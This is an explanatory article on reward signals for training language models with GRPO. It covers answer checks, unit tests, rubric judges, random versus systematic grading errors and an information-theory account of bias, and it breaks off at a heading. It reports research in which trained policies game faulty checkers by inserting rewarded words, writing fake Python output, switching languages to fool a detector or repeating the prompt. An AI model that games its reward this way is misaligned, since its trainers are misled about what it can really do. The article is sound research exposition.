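# Dense feedback from AI judges and the errors it passes on to trained models

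## What are outcome checks and model-judged rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers a prompt several times, a scoring procedure gives each answer a numerical score, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers apply it late in training, once the model can predict text and follow instructions. It shaped how chat assistants respond, and it produced the "reasoning" models that appeared from late 2024, which work through mathematics and code at length before answering.

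A training reward can come from an outcome check or a judge. An outcome check compares the end result with a trusted reference, such as an answer key or a set of software tests, and returns a pass or a fail. That result is close to the truth but carries little information. A judge is a language model that reads another model's answer and grades it, often on many points at once. Its grades carry far more information per attempt, but they contain errors, some of them regular enough for the model in training to learn. Researchers spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to find out whether more detailed grading passes on more of the judge's errors, and when faster learning justifies them.

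### The training loop

The model being trained is usually called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. In each round of training, the policy generates a group of answers, say eight, to a prompt from a fixed collection. The answers differ because the policy draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from its own probabilities. Each answer receives a reward. The optimiser then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

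Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that training on checkable questions can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems, while ordinary fine-tuning makes one or two. The policy's answers are therefore exposed repeatedly to any quirks in the grader.

The optimiser needs an advantage for each answer, meaning how much better it scored than the other attempts at the same prompt. An older method, PPO, trains a second large network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, drops that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. Checkable rewards combined with GRPO now underpin most open reasoning models, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checking. The formula is short:

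Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, μ is the mean reward of the group, and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, roughly the typical distance of a reward from the mean.

Suppose the policy answers a maths question eight times and gets it right twice, so the rewards are two ones and six zeros. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. The average over all eight answers is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The optimiser raises the probability of every token in the two right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages.

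Conventions for calculating the standard deviation vary slightly. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it as above, dividing by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size, as statisticians often do, would give 0.463 and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. GRPO also limits how much the policy changes in two ways. A clipping rule stops reinforcing a change in a token's probability once it has moved far enough from its value when the policy wrote the answer, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a frozen copy of the starting model.

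When all eight answers earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Pass-or-fail rewards often produce such ties on hard questions. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of groups (0.95 to the eighth power). In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), where the policy rewrites questions so that a retrieval system can find the answers, 18.34% of groups earned no reward. A finer score breaks the tie. One failed rewrite may recover the key name in the question while another misses it, and scoring them differently lets the policy learn from the prompt.

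Dividing by σ also erases the scale of the rewards. If a judge scores two wrong answers 0.51 and six other wrong answers 0.50, the mean is 0.5025 and the standard deviation is 0.00433. The advantages are then +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if two answers had been right and six wrong. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, but it matters only when the gap between scores is about as tiny.) So even a very slight preference by the judge can push the policy as hard as the difference between right and wrong does, provided nothing else separates the answers.

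A variant named Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the same eight answers get +0.0075 and −0.0025. It was designed to address a different concern, that dividing by σ inflates the advantages on prompts where nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails. If only one answer in eight is right, for example, that answer gets +2.65. Lambert points out that these prompts can be the hardest and most instructive ones, so removing the division has a drawback too.

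### Where the reward comes from

Answer matching compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. In Lambert's example, the policy is asked to add up the primes below 20. It writes out its working and puts its result in a marked box, and a short program extracts the contents and returns 1 if they equal 77. The reward would be the same even if the working were nonsense. More sophisticated checkers normalise the notation before comparing answers, allow a numerical tolerance, or test whether two formulas are algebraically equal.

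Unit tests run a program on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. For a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, three tests might require 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. A common rule gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes. Some set-ups give a reward proportional to the number of tests passed, which is an easy way to get a finer score without a judge.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, without using a reference answer. It is a language model with a small extra output layer, trained on pairs of answers in which a person, or sometimes another model, has picked the better one. Training fits the scores so that the probability of preferring one answer to another is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. An answer that scores 1 higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores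 2 higher has an 88% chance. Only the differences matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The scores estimate which answer the labellers would have chosen, and labellers can choose the worse answer.

A judge is a language model that receives written instructions, the prompt, and one or two answers, and returns a verdict that a program converts into a reward. Any capable language model can do this without special training. Under the widely copied instructions from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, the judge compares two answers, explains the comparison, and then gives a verdict of A, B or tie. The instructions also tell the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, because judges are known to be biased by such features.

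A rubric breaks the judge's task into a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and the list, and marks each criterion as met or not met. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) combines the marks in the standard way, dividing the weight of the criteria met by the total weight. With four criteria weighted 5, 4, 2 and 1, an answer that meets all but the third scores 10/12, or 0.83. These four criteria can produce thirteen different scores, compared with two for a pass-or-fail check.

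Some rubric criteria are more objective than others. Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator is to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. It requires exactly five artefacts, which anyone can count, and engaging language that stimulates curiosity, which is a matter of taste. Language models often write the rubrics as well. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model receives a science question, a reference answer and instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. Pitfalls have weights of −1 or −2, and the other criteria have weights of 1 to 5.

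A process reward model takes a prompt and a solution divided into steps, and returns a score for each step, commonly −1 for wrong, 0 for neutral and +1 for correct. It learns from labels that mark whether each step is correct, not whether the solution is heading towards the right answer. With answer matching, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, even if some steps are correct and others are not. If it uses step scores instead, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that follow, so different parts of one solution can get different advantages.

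### Why use a judge at all

Most open-ended work has no answer key. Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States with choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A string comparison can check the answer about the president, but no program can settle which poem is better. Much of what people want from an assistant (explanations, advice, summaries, drafts) is closer to the poems. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes rubrics as the standard way of extending reinforcement learning to such tasks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) says rubrics are more attractive than a reward model's single opaque number because people can see which criterion an answer failed and can change what the training rewards.

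Some developers add a judge even where an answer key exists, because a pass or fail on the final answer doesn't measure the reasoning behind it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which rubrics penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions that an answer match would have missed. The drawback is that rubric rewards bring "a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier", as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges, although it generally treats faulty rewards as tolerable.

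### Density and fidelity

Outcome checks and judges differ in density and fidelity, which are easy to confuse, though a signal can have one without the other. Density is how many distinctions a signal makes among attempts or among the parts of one attempt. Fidelity is how closely the signal follows the quality the designer wants.

| | Faithful | Fallible |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse** | A final-answer match: one pass or fail per attempt, against a trusted key | A user's thumbs-up: one click per answer, from someone who may not know whether it is right |
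| **Dense** | A proof checker's feedback on each step of a formal proof | A judge with a rubric: many marks per answer, any of which may be wrong |

Feedback is rarely both dense and faithful. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) obtains such feedback from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands, called tactics, and when a proof fails, Lean reports which tactics were valid and which one failed first. Kim and Yun give one fixed reward to the valid tactics before the first error and another to the failing tactic and everything after it, because the later steps build on an invalid start. They add the resulting advantage to the usual one for the whole proof, and in most of the paper's settings this worked better than training on the whole-proof result alone. However, the feedback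 measures only whether a tactic is valid, and a valid tactic may contribute nothing to finishing the proof.

Fidelity depends on the designer's goal. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the goal is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, meaning that it earns the reward without meeting the goal. (A false negative is a right answer that the check rejects.) By that standard, comparing final answers is much less reliable than it looks.

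Outcome checks also make mistakes, and more often than the phrase "verifiable reward" suggests. Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A crude one treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different, and in the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, rule-based checkers recognise on average 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58% in general science. One audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct. Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong code, because they cover only the cases their writer thought of. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement captures the intended problem. An audit of five formal-mathematics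 benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove.

The "faithful" column is a matter of degree, but the gap between the columns is real. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Both graders return a single pass or fail, so they differ in fidelity but not in density.

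Most comparisons change both properties at once. If an experiment trains one policy on answer matching and another on a rubric judge, the reward goes from sparse and faithful to dense and fallible, and a difference between the policies could come from either change. How to interpret evidence on dense rewards therefore depends on which property each experiment isolates. Kim and Yun change the density while keeping the same checker. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests a dense reward without a judge on one task and with a judge on another. In the first task, the policy must produce a target sequence. The sparse reward is 1 only if the sequence appears in the output, and the dense reward is based on how many single-symbol edits separate the output from the target. In the second, a maths task, the dense reward comes from a language model that gives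 partial credit for any of five key components of the correct solution. A gain on the sequence task is evidence about density, but a gain on the maths task could also come partly from the judge's mistakes.

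## Why do consistent grading errors do more harm than random ones?

A judge that grades one answer in ten wrong may hardly affect training or may ruin it, depending largely on whether its mistakes follow a pattern. A grading error is random if, among answers of the same true quality, no feature of the answer changes the chance of a mistake. It is systematic if some feature does, such as the answer's length or a particular phrase. Training can teach the policy to write answers with features that make systematic errors more likely, which is impossible when the errors are random.

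### Quality, bias and noise

A judge's score for an answer has three parts:

s = q + b + ε

Here q is the answer's true quality, b is the bias (the judge's average error on answers with the same features), and ε is noise, the remaining error, which averages zero. GRPO subtracts the mean score of all attempts at the same prompt from each attempt's score, so bias does harm only when it differs between those attempts.

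Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to the score of every answer that opens with a summary, and its scores also vary at random by about 0.3. The noise is larger than the bias on any single answer, but it partly cancels out over many answers because it raises some scores and lowers others. The bias raises the score every time. Over n answers with summaries, the bias adds up to 0.1 × n, while the noise typically adds up to only 0.3 × √n. Both totals reach 0.9 after nine answers. A training run can easily grade 100,000 answers, and after only 900 the bias totals 90 and the noise about 9.

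Noise still means the policy needs more updates to learn the same amount, because it increases σ, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. If noise and true quality vary equally within a group, σ is 1.41 times what it would be without the noise, and the part of each advantage that reflects quality shrinks by 29%.

The effect of a bias grows during training because more answers receive the bonus as summaries become more common. The effect fades only after the policy has learned to add summaries, when nearly every answer in a group has one and subtracting the group's mean reward removes the bonus.

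### Random errors with pass-or-fail rewards

A pass-or-fail reward can only be right or wrong, so random error means that each verdict has some chance of flipping. Let FPR be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that earn a reward, and FNR the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that don't. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is what the policy can learn from:

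J = (1 − FNR) − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR

With perfect grading, J is 1. With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2, so J is the difference, 0.7.

With eight answers again, two of them right, the mean reward is now (2 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.2)/8 = 0.375 on average. Right answers score 0.525 above it and wrong ones 0.175 below it, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 under perfect grading, so both distances shrink to exactly 0.7 of their former size. Because σ also rises, from 0.43 to about 0.48, dividing by it shrinks the advantages a little more, to roughly +1.08 and −0.36 instead of +1.73 and −0.58.

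Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a mathematical model of GRPO training around this quantity, which statisticians call Youden's index. If p is the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are wrong, then in the simplest version p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. Only J can change sign, so J alone sets the direction:

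- Above zero, wrong answers die out. Errors affect how long this takes but not where it ends, and at J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as long.
- At zero, right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward, and the policy drifts. A coin toss has a J of zero, and so does a judge that passes everything.
- Below zero, wrong answers earn more than right ones, and training makes the policy steadily worse.

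The model needs two qualifications. If the policy never solves a prompt, p stays at 1 however good the grading is. GRPO also penalizes drifting from the starting policy, which makes the policy settle at a compromise that depends on J, so random errors lower final accuracy as well as slow learning.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verdicts of the unit tests at chosen rates. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. These are the results after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs:

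| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. Training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, so it is not known whether they would eventually have caught up.

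The two rows with J = 0.3 also show false positives costing more than false negatives, and the division by σ suggests why. When accuracy is about 13%, a judge that refuses 70% of right answers hands out few rewards, and σ is about 0.19. A judge that accepts 70% of wrong answers hands out many, and σ is about 0.44. The same J therefore produces larger advantages in the first case. (With groups of eight the difference is smaller than these figures imply, but it has the same direction.)

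In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that a model could learn mathematics nearly as well when many of its rewards were randomly reversed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of questions, so that every wrong answer to an affected question earned 1 and every right answer earned 0. With 40% of questions reversed, which makes J 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% without any reversals. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

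By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero with 30% of questions reversed. J was 0.4, and the theory predicts slow learning at worst, so J alone isn't enough to predict the result. Lv and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's weaker reasoning before training.

The Qwen result may also have more to do with the model than with random errors being harmless. In another run, Lv and colleagues dropped the answer check and rewarded the policy for using stock reasoning phrases from a list of 40. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, so most of the gain on this benchmark required no information about which answers were right. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where purely random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had seen the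 benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. Tolerance of random errors measured with Qwen models on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence about other models and tasks.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on code. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with three unit tests each. Each time a task came up, they made a new random draw and, with probability p, reversed the verdicts for the whole group of answers. Reversing a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. Up to p = 20%, the average share of tests passed stayed within one point of the error-free result of 89.0%. It was about two points below that result at 30% and much lower at 40% and above. These results are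 quite uncertain because there were only 90 validation problems. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Plesner and colleagues found that, at a 10% error rate, flipping individual answers lowered the best score by almost four points in each of two models, while reversing whole groups lowered it by less than one. Lv and colleagues had avoided individual flips because they expected them only to make rewards sparser. Plesner and colleagues had just one or two runs for the individual flips, but there is a plausible reason for the gap. If all eight answers in a group are right and the grader reverses the whole group, they still tie, so every advantage is zero. If it wrongly fails just one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. The resulting updates average out over time, but they are large and become more frequent as the policy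 improves.

The same study suggests that a real judge's errors shouldn't be treated as random. When a small language model (Qwen3-4B) predicted the test results instead of running the tests, the policy's score peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's own scores kept rising. With a larger judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy's score peaked at 87.1%. The comparison uses only one run per judge and doesn't identify the mistakes responsible. Still, one would expect the small judge's scores to rise as the policy's score fell if the policy had found something that this judge wrongly rewards.

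Wrong answer keys also produce errors that don't average out, because the same wrong answer earns the reward each time the question comes up. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that earlier claims of robustness to wholly incorrect keys were mistaken because some of the supposedly incorrect answers were right (16.4%, according to Gupta and Joshi). After removing these, Zhu and Kang found that a model trained on wrong keys did 8–10% worse in mathematics than one trained on correct keys. Real annotation errors in a database-query task lowered performance by 5–12%.

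Those losses are serious, but smaller than expected from J. If every answer key is wrong, every right answer goes unrewarded and J can't be above zero, so the policy shouldn't learn at all. J summarises random errors well but becomes unreliable when errors consistently affect particular answers.

### Injecting systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran the most direct comparison of random and systematic errors. They trained models on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because these answers can be checked perfectly. That let them add their own grading errors and still measure true accuracy throughout. The main experiments trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each. They set the difficulty so that the models began at roughly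 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with perfect grading.

They then corrupted the checker with random or systematic errors. For the random errors, they flipped 20% or 50% of the verdicts on either right or wrong answers. For systematic false negatives, they made the checker reject right answers that contained a common LaTeX marker for displayed formulas. For systematic false positives, they made it accept either answers close to the correct value or any output containing a chosen word. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

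| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Steady improvement |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Refuses 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Refuses right answers with the LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
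| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delay" means that accuracy lags behind the error-free run but ends up close to it. The term is too mild for the OLMo run in which half of the correct answers were marked wrong, because accuracy was still 13.5 points behind when training ended.

Systematic false negatives were fairly benign, and the LaTeX rule did much less damage to OLMo than random rejections. The policy can learn to avoid a predictable rejection, here by dropping the marker, and the grading is accurate after that. However, OLMo lost 8.9 points under the opposite rule, which rejected right answers without the marker. In an extreme test of systematic false negatives, the checker rejected every answer in English, so almost no right answers were rewarded at first. Qwen learned to reply in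 Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

False positives become more common during training because the policy learns to produce them. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer was earning a reward by about step 50. Answers to the same question then received the same reward, so learning stopped. Accuracy stayed at the level it had reached, since learning approximate arithmetic does not interfere with exact arithmetic.

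The two words had very different effects because of the habits that came with them. With "Certainly", the policy began its replies with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote something resembling a Python program, followed by supposed output containing an invented number, since nothing ever ran the program. The checker rewarded these replies every time, so training replaced working arithmetic with a format in which the policy couldn't do arithmetic.

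The overall pattern held across three repeat runs, with two other versions of the training algorithm, and in OLMo3-32B. The evidence still comes from one narrow task, with errors that the researchers designed. The researchers could prevent some of the damage by using the perfect checker on a fraction of the training steps, although the runs that collapsed needed it much more often.

### Why the error rate doesn't predict the outcome

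The word "python" was rare at first, so the corrupted checker made few false positives. Its J was close to 1, and an audit before training would have rated it highly. The checker that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers had a J of only 0.5 but did far less damage.

Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted near misses both above and below the correct value. When they halved the range so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates, the checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse policies, especially for OLMo. Accepting errors on both sides leaves the policy aiming roughly at the correct value, while accepting them on one side probably teaches it to aim too high or too low.

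To predict the result of rewarding a phrase, Egashira and colleagues use two measurements from the untrained model. One is how often the phrase appears. The other is its conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the answers that contain it:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) × Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the answers yᵢ in Sₜ

Sₜ is the set of answers containing phrase t, |Sₜ| is the number of answers in that set, and A* is the advantage that perfect grading would give. A phrase's conditional advantage is positive when the answers containing it are better on average than the group as a whole. In the group of eight with two right answers, a phrase that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3 = +0.96. A phrase that appears in three wrong answers and no right ones has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

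The researchers measured both quantities for three-word phrases in 9,216 answers from untrained OLMo. They then trained 51 separate policies, each with a checker that accepted anything containing one particular phrase. Four of the results illustrate the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
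| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, whether they were common or rare. These phrases appear in ordinary correct solutions, so they spread as the policy improves, until every answer gets the reward and learning stops. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage either did almost no harm or destroyed the policy, depending on how common they were. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the policy trained to produce it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it disappeared.

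The phrase's frequency may matter because it affects which of two ways of earning the reward spreads first. At the start, a wrong answer with the phrase always earns the reward while an honest attempt usually fails, so both the phrase and correct arithmetic can become more common. If the phrase is rare, correct arithmetic may become common first. Nearly every answer in a group then earns the reward anyway, so adding the phrase brings no extra advantage. If the phrase is common enough to spread first, correct arithmetic loses its advantage for the same reason, and the skill can decay.

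The two measurements are a useful but imprecise guide. The experiment tested only phrases that appeared in 5–15% of answers, and single words were less predictable than three-word phrases.

### Leaky tests that inflated the training score

Some systematic errors do much less harm. Zhang studied the false positives of real unit tests, which let the same wrong program through every time, in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks under two reward schemes. In one, a program had to pass the task's original tests (about three), and in the other, about a hundred extra tests from a later project called MBPP+. Everything else was the same, and each scheme had five runs of 400 steps.

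The original tests gave training scores 8.37 points higher than the extra tests did. But on 292 held-out tasks, all scored with the extra tests, the policies trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 worse. Overly strict extra tests explain only part of the inflated training score, because Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and judged 48% to be wrong. The rest included sound programs that failed because an extra test was faulty.

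False positives also didn't become more common as training went on. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the tests kept accepting them. On the task with the most false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, which suggests that the policy hadn't settled on one trick. With two other small models, many of the rewarded programs were also wrong, but their share of the rewards didn't grow.

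Gaps in tests cause errors that are systematic within each task but, unlike the "python" error, share no feature across tasks that the policy could learn. A word like "python" can earn the reward on every question, so thousands of updates push the policy towards it. A gap in one task's tests rewards a particular bug in that task, and a program that sorts a list incorrectly won't earn the reward on a question about dates.

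The result is less reassuring than it seems, because training under either scheme improved held-out MBPP scores by only two or three points, which left little improvement for a bad reward to reduce. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might also learn general ways to pass weak tests, and Zhang makes no claim about them.

### What makes a systematic error learnable

The policy has to produce the rewarded feature by chance before training can reinforce it. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that had destroyed the other policies had no effect. The same model did worse than the base models with "Certainly", and most versions of the near-miss rule made it collapse instead of plateau. The same judge error can therefore be harmless for one policy and damaging for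 another.

The error also has to occur often enough that exploiting it earns more reward than answering correctly. When the checker accepted "python" only half the time, both policies learned almost normally and did not exploit the error. A wrong answer containing the word earned 0.5 on average, while a policy that has learned the arithmetic earns about 0.9. When the checker accepted the word 80% of the time, the rewards for the two strategies were much closer. Training was slow, and Qwen started to collapse before recovering after about 100 steps.

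Some features are also harder for a policy to control than others. Adding a word is easy, but Egashira and colleagues found that policies struggled to exploit a checker that accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths. In most versions, fewer than 30% of wrong answers fell within the range, and the checker's errors only delayed training. The policies more often hit a range around 300 tokens, which was close to the length their answers would have had anyway.

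Errors that a model can learn aren't always destructive. "Certainly" was easy to learn and left most of the arithmetic intact. The phrase-counting reward that Lv and colleagues used did more damage. It worked well until the policy began to overuse the phrases and kept reconsidering its reasoning, sometimes after reaching the right answer, until it ran out of space to state an answer.

A developer with some trusted answers could estimate a suspicious feature's frequency and conditional advantage before training. It is harder to know which features to suspect. Egashira and colleagues knew what to look for because they had planted the errors themselves, but a developer using a language-model judge has no list of the phrases and formats it wrongly rewards.

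## Does a denser signal carry more of the judge's bias?

A developer who can't list what a judge wrongly rewards might hope to limit the damage by asking the judge for less feedback, since a single pass or fail seems to leave less room for bias than marks on twenty criteria. Whether this works depends on what detailed feedback does to a model, which researchers have disagreed about since before rubric training.

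### Precise training, imperfect raters

In their late-2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, partly because they think training acts on a model far more precisely than upbringing acts on a child. Steven Byrnes quotes their comparison in a critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). They argue that parents can only offer examples, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents want. With full access to a brain, an optimisation algorithm could instead "calculate the precise modifications to the synaptic weights" that would bring about a desired change. Trainers have that access to a neural network. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the training objective, then adjusts all the weights together.

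The argument extends easily to dense rewards, though the quoted passages don't discuss them. If training reliably pushes a model towards whatever earns reward, each extra distinction in the reward gives the trainer one more thing to control. With twenty criteria, for example, the trainer can reward stated assumptions, cited sources and a lack of padding, as well as the right answers that a pass-or-fail grade rewards.

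Eliezer Yudkowsky had already given a reason to worry about that precision in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), his list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI. He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that learns exactly what raters reward also learns their mistakes, because predicting a rater's scores as well as possible requires predicting those mistakes too. Yudkowsky was writing about people, but the argument applies to any rater whose errors follow a pattern.

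In the same MIRI essay, Yudkowsky anticipates an objection about density. He compares training with natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced a species that invented contraception. He expects some readers to reply that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck" than natural selection, so trainers can specify what they want in more detail. He answers that evolution is the only observed case of an outer optimiser producing general intelligence, and that alignment failed there. A single case can't show whether the bottleneck caused the failure, but the point about raters doesn't depend on this argument.

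Belrose and Pope disagree with Yudkowsky less here than in their forecasts, because their comparison is about how accurately training can hit a target, while his point about raters is about whether the target is the right one. Byrnes draws a similar line, noting that a reward learned from human feedback approximates "the preferences of human adults" and that anyone who thinks the approximation is good should argue for that directly. An optimiser that accurately follows a biased score will produce a model with the same bias. The effect of dense feedback therefore depends on how much of the extra information is bias.

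### Counting the bits

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail check therefore carries at most one bit per attempt on average, and less when the result is easy to guess. The average is 0.81 bits if the policy passes a quarter of the time, 0.29 bits if it passes 5% of the time, and zero if it never passes.

A judge that marks K yes-or-no criteria can supply at most K bits of information, and only if the criteria are independent and each is met half the time. Ten criteria that all depend on whether an answer looks polished carry little more than one bit between them. Adding up the marks can lose a little more information, because different combinations can give the same total. For example, four independent criteria that are each met half the time carry four bits, but if they are weighted 5, 4, 2 and 1, the total score carries only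 3.6.

Information theory offers an exact way of dividing these bits, parallel to the earlier division of a score into quality, bias and noise:

H(S) = I(S; Q) + I(S; F | Q) + H(S | Q, F)

H(S) is the total information in the score S, and I(S; Q) is the information the score carries about true quality Q. The bias is I(S; F | Q), the information the score carries about an irrelevant feature F, such as a confident tone, among answers of equal quality. The noise is H(S | Q, F), the part of the score that remains unpredictable once quality and the feature are known.

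Suppose half of the policy's answers are right and half are wrong, and half of each group sounds confident. A judge passes every right answer and every confident wrong one. It passes 75% of answers, so each verdict carries 0.81 bits of information, 0.31 about correctness and 0.50 about tone. The table compares this judge with three other graders.

| Grader | Total bits | Quality | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
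| Perfect answer key | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge that also passes confident wrong answers | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Judge that also passes half of wrong answers at random | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Four independent criteria, one of which really measures tone | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last row assumes that quality has three independent aspects and that answers meet each criterion half the time. The rubric passes on twice as much information about tone per attempt as the biased pass-or-fail judge, but tone makes up 25% of its signal instead of 62%. A denser signal can carry more bias, but how much it does carry also depends on the judge's fidelity. A four-bit rubric whose signal was only 5% bias would carry 0.2 bits of bias per attempt, less than the pass-or-fail judge does.

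Even feedback with very little information per verdict can transmit a bias that is, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "compactly describable", such as a preference for long answers. Such a bias takes few bits to specify. Picking one preference out of a thousand takes about ten bits. If a run grades 100,000 answers and each verdict contains only a thousandth of a bit about that preference, the run can transmit up to 100 bits about it.

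However, bit counts only give an upper limit on how much a policy could learn about a judge's bias. They don't show the direction or size of the optimiser's updates, which in GRPO depend on the advantages.

### When all eight answers are wrong

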